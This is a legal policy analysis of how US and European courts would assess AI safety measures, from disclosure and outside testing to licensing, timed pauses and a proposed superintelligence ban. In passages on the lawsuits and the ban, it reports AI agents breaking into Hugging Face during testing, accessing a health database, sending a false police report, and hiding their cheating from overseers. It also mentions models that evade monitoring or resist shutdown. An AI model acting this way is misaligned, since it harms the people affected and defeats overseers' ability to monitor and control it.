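Congress needs much less evidence than an agency to justify a restriction. Under rational-basis review, which applies to ordinary economic laws, judges uphold a statute if they can imagine a sensible reason for it. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The law may often have been wasteful, but the Court left that judgment to the legislature. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court said that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

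This test is close to the opposite of the European rule against acting on hypothetical risks. If Congress banned large training runs to prevent extinction, a developer could not win by showing that the last steps towards extinction were conjecture, or that licensing might have worked as well. Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce would cover commercial AI training. The test would therefore pose no serious obstacle to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes as a permanent prohibition.

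Developers could also ask for compensation, because the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Courts usually consider how much value the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. As in the EU, a claim against a training ban would be difficult because companies could still use their chips and data centres, but it would be stronger if the government seized them. If a claim succeeded, the government would normally have to pay compensation, but the ban could stay in place.

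Governments also have some freedom to destroy property that threatens others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying them for the lost trees. The government could cite this case if it made developers delete a model, but it would have to show that the model was a comparable threat.

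### Is a model speech?

A developer's best chance against Congress is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most helpful decision for developers is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing its source code online. Two of three judges on a federal appeals panel in California held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They found the licensing system unlawful because it gave officials too much discretion over what people could publish.

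*Bernstein* is a weak precedent, however. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, because the government relaxed its rules. The panel also limited its reasoning to source code that people can read. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, which nobody can read as an explanation. A court could protect a researcher's article about a model, and even the code used to train it, without protecting the numbers.

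Training is further from speech than publication is, because it consists of running calculations on chips. Developers would reply that they choose the training data and shape how the model answers, and would cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided any of these questions.

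The answer would determine how closely judges examined a ban.

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show | Nearest European equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic regulation | A legitimate aim and a conceivable reason to think the law helps | Suitability |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Restrictions on speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | A looser version of necessity |
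| Strict scrutiny | Restrictions based on what speech says | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means | Necessity, with less deference |

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how courts can apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at a feared harm. Congress passed a law banning TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on Americans. TikTok called this speculation and proposed milder measures, such as warnings to users and restrictions on sharing data. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law without dissent. It accepted that lawmakers must often predict events without complete evidence, and gave weight to the government's view that nobody could reliably check whether TikTok kept its promises.

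The requirement that a law be narrowly tailored resembles the necessity step, but intermediate scrutiny allows a law to go somewhat further than necessary. If licensing would reduce the danger of AI catastrophe exactly as much as a training ban, the ban would fail the necessity step as written. It could still survive intermediate scrutiny unless its extra burden on speech was substantial.

Speech law can also favour a broad measure over a precise one. A compute limit applies regardless of what a model can say. A law against releasing models that explain how to make dangerous viruses is much narrower, but it depends on the content of their answers, so a developer could argue for strict scrutiny. The government would reply that the law regulates what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. It could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld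 a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. The narrower law would clearly be easier to defend under the European test.

### State laws and federal override

States have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must report the most serious safety incidents within 15 days.

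New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the legislature removed that rule as part of an agreement with the governor. Bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts also emphasize published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

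Disclosure duties can also be challenged in court, because a law that forces a company to publish something compels speech. Courts usually accept duties to state plain facts about a product, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. Requiring an AI company to publish a model's test results would be fairly safe, but the company could more easily challenge a duty to state what chance of catastrophe it considers acceptable, by arguing that this demands its opinions.

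Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test is the closest that ordinary American economic law comes to the balancing step. Companies rarely win under it, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) some justices doubted that judges could make such comparisons at all. The Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. A state that banned large training runs within its borders could rely on *Ross*, but companies could train elsewhere.

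The federal government can override state laws, but Congress does not appear to have done so for frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Senator Schatz and other Democrats have introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to his office.

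Several bills would have a more direct effect. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. That month's draft of the Great American AI Act could displace three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The act's disclosure rules closely follow the state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found, so developers would keep many of the same duties, but states could not add stricter ones. Obernolte later introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), which provides for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set minimum standards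 and let states go further.

### The suits against developers

Some Americans are asking judges to restrict AI development without waiting for legislation. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that AI agents also accessed an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police.

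EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching such systems. Such an order would be close to a training ban. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups allege are unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community.

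The groups must first show they are entitled to sue. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The groups say they have had to do this (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

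Much of the complaint relies on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". A company cannot easily keep its leaders' statements out of court, but an executive's estimate is no stronger evidence than an expert survey. The reported attacks are more useful to the groups, although these attacks support controls on dangerous agents more directly than they support a halt to all further development.

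The companies could argue that California's legislature already considered catastrophic AI risk and chose to require disclosure when it passed SB 53. The groups could answer that a duty to publish a safety plan does not permit anyone to create a nuisance. No court appears to have ruled so far.

Even if the groups won, they might not get the order they want. American judges generally try to make an injunction no more burdensome than necessary to protect the plaintiff, which is much like the necessity step. A judge could ask why secure testing environments or outside supervision would not be enough. Florida has requested a milder order in its own case against OpenAI, which would ban the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want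 to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

California is also suing OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because the company tested dangerous models in an environment it had not properly secured. This claim is narrower than the nonprofits', and a judge could accept it without deciding whether AI might destroy humanity.

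### Three measures under American and European law

If Congress required developers to publish their safety tests and report serious incidents, the statute would almost certainly pass rational-basis review, and the main dispute would be over compelled speech. European judges would probably see the same duty as a light burden on business, so American courts could review disclosure requirements more strictly, especially if Congress demanded predictions or value judgments. A developer might also claim compensation if the government published trade secrets that it had promised to keep confidential.

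Courts would be much more likely to strike down a licensing rule that an agency issued under an old statute. Under the major questions doctrine, the agency would probably lose because Congress had not clearly given it the power, and the court might never consider whether AI was dangerous. The European Commission also needs a legal basis for its rules, but EU law has no direct equivalent of this doctrine. Once the Commission has the power, EU courts conduct only a limited review of the measure it chooses. If an American agency had clear authority, a court would examine its evidence and reasons in a broadly similar way, but without a separate balancing step.

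Courts would probably uphold a congressional ban on AI training if they treated training as ordinary business conduct. For the same ban, the EU legislature would need scientific support for the danger and a reason for rejecting milder measures, and it would have to respect the freedoms of research and business. European law is formally stricter about such a ban, though limited judicial review narrows the difference in practice.

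American law would become stricter than EU law if the Supreme Court held that training a model is speech and that the ban depended on the model's content. The government would then have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work, and courts would not give it the wide discretion that EU judges usually give lawmakers. If the Court instead applied intermediate scrutiny, as in *TikTok*, Congress could rely on reasonable predictions about the danger. Congress would be wise to hold hearings on the escapes of 2026 and record why it rejected licensing, even though rational-basis review would require neither.

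## Can a government break the law by doing too little?

A government can break the law by protecting people too little as well as by restricting them too much. Courts have applied this duty to protect to climate change and toxic waste even where some scientific questions about the harm remained open. But they have set the minimum level of protection low and mostly let governments choose the measures. A court might therefore require a government to investigate and supervise dangerous AI models, but it would be very unlikely to order a ban on training them.

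### The rule against insufficient protection

German lawyers also call proportionality the *Übermaßverbot*, or prohibition of excess. Its counterpart is the *Untermaßverbot*, the rule against insufficient protection, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted in a 1993 judgment on abortion. Under this rule, lawmakers who have a duty to protect life must provide adequate and effective protection, based on a careful investigation of the facts.

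Suppose the health ministry has the two animal studies of the sweetener and the hospital reports, and does nothing. If the evidence were strong enough, this would break the rule against insufficient protection. The ministry could still choose between a label and a dose limit, since both might be lawful.

This minimum is harder to enforce than the limit on excessive measures. Judges have a definite act to examine when a company challenges a ban, but when citizens complain of inaction, the state could have protected them in many different ways, and judges who named the missing measure would be making policy. The German Federal Constitutional Court explained this difference in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), its ruling on climate change. It finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable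 or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

### The German climate order

The complainants, some of them children, argued that Germany's 2019 climate law was too weak. The law required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, as a step towards climate neutrality by 2050.

The complainants did not persuade the Court that Germany had breached its duty to protect life and health. The Court said it would be manifestly unsuitable to cut emissions without aiming for climate neutrality, and completely inadequate to let climate change continue unchecked and only adapt to the consequences. Germany had done neither. Two studies predicted that existing policies would cut emissions by only about 51% or 52%, but the Court found no breach because the government still had time to make up the difference.

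The complainants won on another ground, which was closer to ordinary proportionality. An official advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its share to limit warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed people to use up much of that budget by 2030 and did not adequately regulate emissions after that. Because the warming is largely irreversible, a later government might have to restrict almost everything people do. The German Federal Constitutional Court held that this placed a disproportionate risk on future freedom. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out the later reductions, but let parliament decide how large they should be.

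A similar argument could be made for AI. If developers published models that could help people make biological weapons, nobody could recall the copies, and a later government might have to monitor ordinary computing much more closely. The comparison is loose because scientists can estimate a carbon budget, but nobody knows how many such releases would leave governments with only severe options.

### Two judgments from Strasbourg

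The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, applies the European Convention on Human Rights to 46 countries. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women and four individuals complained about Switzerland's climate policy. The Court found that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life because it had not quantified its national emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had been too slow to adopt and carry out the necessary laws.

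The Court gave Switzerland little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what targets to set, but wide discretion over how to meet them. It left the government to choose the specific measures under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Convention's member states. That supervision is still open, and the committee considered Switzerland's response insufficient and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

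Under this distinction between aims and means, a court could ask a government to state its chosen level of protection against AI catastrophe and leave it free to choose between testing and licensing. But the court in the Swiss case could draw on the Paris Agreement's temperature limits and decades of climate research, and no treaty sets a comparable limit for AI.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned the right to life. For decades, criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live, according to the Court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping put Terra dei Fuochi* (2025). Researchers had recorded higher cancer rates and polluted groundwater, but could not say exactly how the pollution had affected each resident. The Court took a precautionary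 approach and held that this uncertainty did not remove Italy's duty to protect residents, according to Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers.

Italy had been slow to decontaminate the land, punished the dumping too lightly, and provided too little health screening and information, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life*. The Court gave Italy two years to act. Italy had to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025). These instructions were more specific than those the Court gave Switzerland, but Italy could still decide, for instance, how to clean up each site.

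### The International Court of Justice on climate change

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' highest court, said in an advisory opinion that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuel production, may be breaking international law.

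States may choose their own measures, but the ICJ found that their discretion over national climate plans is limited, because each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. The court's opinion is not binding, and the court did not find any particular state at fault. The opinion also concerned the environment, and an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would not obviously count as environmental harm.

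### The case for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. International human rights law places no direct obligations on AI companies, but it requires states to protect people from threats to life, including those that private companies create. Druzin and colleagues combine this duty with the precautionary principle and conclude that governments must act even while scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

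Their argument relies partly on precaution being a general principle of international law. Precaution appears in treaties on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". However, a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law it covers only the environment. The principle is better established in the EU, but Ferri (2025) finds in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* that even there its scope and enforceability in court are uncertain.

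A separate international duty to take precautions against AI is therefore doubtful. It may also be unnecessary, at least in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights applied a precautionary approach under the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo*.

It is less clear that the right to life covers a danger as remote as extinction. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life even if nobody has died. Druzin and colleagues cite its 2022 decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, about islanders whose homes the rising sea might threaten within 10 to 15 years. The decision supports them less than they suggest, because the committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect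 them.

They also rely on European judgments about dangerous activities, such as a 2004 ruling against Turkey over a rubbish tip. Methane exploded there and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The ruling shows that a government must act on a credible warning, but the judges already knew the warning had been right.

The biggest weakness is the kind of uncertainty involved. Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, possible risks whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they put extinction from AI in the last group. The courts in the climate and toxic waste cases dealt with uncertainty about the size of the harm or who would suffer it, but nobody seriously disputed that greenhouse gases warm the planet or that burning toxic waste is dangerous. Someone suing to make the state prevent extinction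 from AI would be closer to the woman who sued over CERN's collider, but would have better evidence and far more expert support than she did.

A claim based on people misusing AI to cause mass death, or on AI agents attacking hospitals and power grids, would rest on better evidence than one based on human extinction. A court could find that a government must address those dangers without deciding whether AI might end humanity.

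### What the duty would contain

The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to have rules for dangerous activities that cover "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". It also expects those in charge to take practical steps to protect people. Druzin and colleagues would apply this duty to AI but do not examine which measures it would require.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go much further at one point, arguing that governments should not let developers market AI products until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Nobody fully understands any large model, so this would amount to a ban on release. It would also put the burden of proof on developers, which they admit does not yet have enough international support. The ICJ held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach did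 not reverse the burden of proof.

EU case law offers some support for a duty to act, but not for one so strict. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice said that the EU legislature had to act once it became aware of serious scientific information alleging possible health risks from a fairly new product. But the Court was upholding restrictions that the legislature had already adopted, so it did not have to decide whether failing to adopt any would have been unlawful.

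### Who could sue?

A danger that threatens everybody can be hard to bring before a court. In the Swiss case, the four women could not show that climate change affected them severely enough as individuals, so only the association could pursue the complaint about climate policy. But in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court rejected the associations' complaints and accepted those of residents of officially listed municipalities. The Court seems to treat climate change as an exception, which would make it hard for a campaign group to sue over AI.

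The German Federal Constitutional Court makes it easier for individuals to sue. It held that people can be individually affected even if nearly everyone else is too, although it did not let environmental associations sue on nature's behalf. The EU's own courts are stricter. In *Carvalho*, they rejected a climate case by families from several countries because EU legislation did not affect the families differently from other people.

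If a German resident sued Germany over AI, the government could answer that the most capable models come from the United States and China. The Court rejected a similar argument about emissions. Germany produces about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide, but the Court said Germany must still cut its share and seek international agreements, partly because other countries are more likely to cooperate if they see Germany acting.

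This reply works less well for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in Germany reduces warming as much as a tonne avoided anywhere else, whereas stopping a minor German developer might not make a catastrophe any less likely. The duty to seek international agreements is easier to apply to AI, since a government could share test results and negotiate common rules even if its country had no leading AI company.

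Suing the countries where the models are trained would be harder still. Six young people from Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other countries, but the Strasbourg court found it inadmissible, as the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* reports. It held that the other countries' emissions did not bring the applicants within those countries' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view of cross-border environmental damage in 2017. But the duty to protect is weakest in the United States, which has most of the leading developers. The United States has not accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, and its constitutional law does not generally require the government to protect people from private harm, as the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989).

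### Which measures could a court require?

A European court could most easily require disclosure and mandatory risk assessment. In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy's failures included not properly investigating the danger or informing the public. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg court ruled against Romania for failing to assess the risks of a gold mine that used cyanide and to inform the people living nearby. A government with no way to learn what AI models can do would be in a similar position.

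The EU AI Act already imposes duties of this kind, so someone suing a member state would have to show that those duties fall significantly short. The strongest case would probably concern models that companies keep for internal use, which the Act may not cover.

A court might also require some form of independent checking, as the Strasbourg court did for Italy's waste, though it would probably let the government choose between outside testers and its own inspectors. It is less likely to require licensing. The Strasbourg court mentions licensing among the rules for dangerous activities, but a government could argue that close supervision protects people well enough. That argument would be much weaker if supervision had failed for years, as Italy's efforts had.

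Judges are unlikely to order a general pause, but they might find that officials should have stopped a particular model. Under *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. If inspectors learned that a model was helping a group prepare a biological attack and left it running, a court could hold the state responsible for the resulting deaths without ruling on other models.

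To obtain a training ban, a claimant would have to show that all the milder measures together were completely inadequate or fell significantly short. A government could cite credible scientists who think testing and supervision are enough, and judges would probably defer to its choice. Scientific disagreement can help a government defend either a ban or a decision not to impose one.

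## Which AI measures would pass a proportionality test?

On present evidence, disclosure, mandatory risk assessment and outside testing would probably pass the EU's proportionality test. Licensing would probably pass for models with known dangerous capabilities, and a time-limited pause could pass if researchers used it to study a specific danger. A broadly worded training ban with no review date would probably fail.

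These verdicts are estimates of how European judges might apply their case law. No court has ruled on any of these measures under the proportionality test. Most of the proposals are American, so the verdicts assume that the EU legislature has adopted similar texts. They also assume that the EU wants AI catastrophe to be very unlikely but accepts a small remaining risk, as it does with laboratory research on dangerous viruses.

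### Disclosure

California's SB 53 is the best-known disclosure law for advanced AI. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Ziosi points out in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI rules elsewhere.

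Disclosure is suitable because published safety plans let outside experts look for weaknesses, and incident reports let officials see whether several companies have the same problem. Voluntary publication would be milder, but a company that has just had an embarrassing incident has the most reason to stay silent. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote in their September letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

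Publishing this information places a light burden on companies unless the details would help thieves or attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). A credible scientific reason for concern is enough to justify such a mild duty, and the incidents of 2026 provide much stronger grounds.

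### Mandatory risk assessment

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over how fast the whole industry advances. Amodei runs a leading developer, so he may favour rules that his company can afford more easily than smaller rivals can.

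Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. An assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The EU AI Act already requires risk assessments, but it may not cover models that companies do not release.

Disclosure alone would not protect people equally well, since a company can publish only what it knows. If it never checked whether its model could evade monitoring, it could truthfully report that it had found no problem.

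The main difficulty is deciding which models count as new. Suppose a full assessment costs €2 million and a developer updates its models 40 times a year. Assessing every update would cost €80 million, while assessing only the two that add significant capabilities would cost €4 million and might protect people almost as well. A duty to assess every small update could therefore fail at the necessity step. A duty to assess only significant advances would probably pass, and justifying it would take little more evidence than justifying a disclosure duty, because its purpose is to find out how large the danger is.

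### Outside testing

Amodei's second principle would require companies to submit frontier models for testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. Under the third, companies would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices.

Self-assessment is milder, but a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favor. It can also overlook things, as when OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing.

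A voluntary scheme would be another milder option. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord encourages other companies to do something similar. But he also says that one company defecting is enough to endanger the public, which is a good argument for making the duty compulsory. The groups that signed the September letter also want mandatory, independent audits.

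Mandatory testing of the most capable models would probably be proportionate. The government would need evidence that companies' own checks can miss serious dangers, and the Hugging Face break-in provides it. A test takes time and money but ends, whereas an embedded evaluator sees trade secrets every day and is one more person whom a spy could bribe or impersonate. One more such person adds little risk at a company with thousands of employees, but a start-up with 15 employees and an unremarkable model would have a good argument that testing was enough.

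### Licensing

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and to get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under Amodei's milder proposal, the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but a company could otherwise go ahead. The Senate draft from September would pair a similar power with a duty of care for AI companies, Stan reports.

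A power to block training protects the public as well as a licensing law only if officials have time to examine the company's plan before training starts. If a company gives three weeks' notice and officials need eight weeks, training starts before they have finished. Under a licensing law the company would have to wait, so slow officials would delay the developer instead of putting the public at risk. A compromise would be to require 60 days' notice, after which the company could proceed unless officials objected. A developer could cite that as a less restrictive alternative to a licensing law that sets no deadline for officials to decide.

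American officials have already held back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and release it in restricted tiers. These episodes show that a government can restrict particular models without licensing the whole industry, but not whether the restrictions prevented any harm.

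Officials would also have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. EU judges would probably defer to officials on the science but expect them to give reasons and follow a careful procedure, which Amodei also asks for.

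A 2024 American Enterprise Institute paper argued for regulating applications of AI, which would be milder than requiring licenses for the models themselves. That approach suits medical software, whose maker wants to sell it openly and will apply for permission. But like the AI Act's tiers for uses of AI, it does little about catastrophic risks.

Requiring a licence to release models that give expert help with dangerous viruses would probably pass a proportionality test, because the evidence concerns a specific capability and the authority can test the finished model. Requiring a licence to train any large model is more doubtful, because officials would be judging a model that does not exist yet and most applicants might be harmless.

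### A timed pause

An open letter in 2023 asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs did not do so. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter in a draft bill on data centres.

Amodei's current proposal is much narrower. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, nobody could use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Training could continue with older models, and the company could still sell the new one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

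Whether a waiting period is suitable depends on how much time it would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The gain is small because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can automate nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

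Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait needed is probably longer, because a shorter wait produced 2.6 days of delay per day, which suggests that longer waits add less delay per day.

A pause in training could achieve little if other research continued. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that such a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. A government that stopped large training runs but let other AI research continue might therefore struggle to show that its pause was suitable.

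The obvious milder alternative is for labs to wait voluntarily. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,224 signatures, employees of the leading AI companies ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Paying for those tools would be one of the mildest precautionary responses available. The signatories also say that the world still lacks the tools to carry out a general pause, which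 is an argument against imposing one immediately.

Amodei's wait would probably pass because customers would lose little, but the law would have to stop rivals from buying access to the new model and using it for AI research. A six-month pause on all large training runs would need more evidence. It could pass after a serious incident if the government identified a specific danger and had good reason to expect that researchers could learn something important about it in six months.

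### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill, introduced in September 2026, combines the three highest rungs of the ladder. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Advanced systems would then need approval before deployment. The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how quickly the government set up a new department and wrote the rules.

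*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill from before the full text was released, defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first part of the bill's definition as exceeding human cognitive ability. A model that matches but does not exceed human performance on most tasks would be illegal under the summary's wording but might be legal under the wording Cappelletti describes.

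The bill would also outlaw systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Roll Call lists others, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

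Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, a dangerous model could be repaired, with the new agency supervising the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown. Superintelligent systems would have to be destroyed. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

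### Why only a ban might be enough

The best legal argument for a ban is that the harm would be irreversible, nobody has a reliable test for whether a highly capable model is safe, and the danger can arise before release. If all three claims are true, every milder measure, including risk assessment, outside testing and licensing, depends on somebody recognising a dangerous model in time, and a single failure could be permanent.

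The Hugging Face break-in during testing supports the second and third claims. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. A test is much less informative if the model conceals what it does. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His statement is an argument for slowing down, which is a less restrictive measure than a ban.

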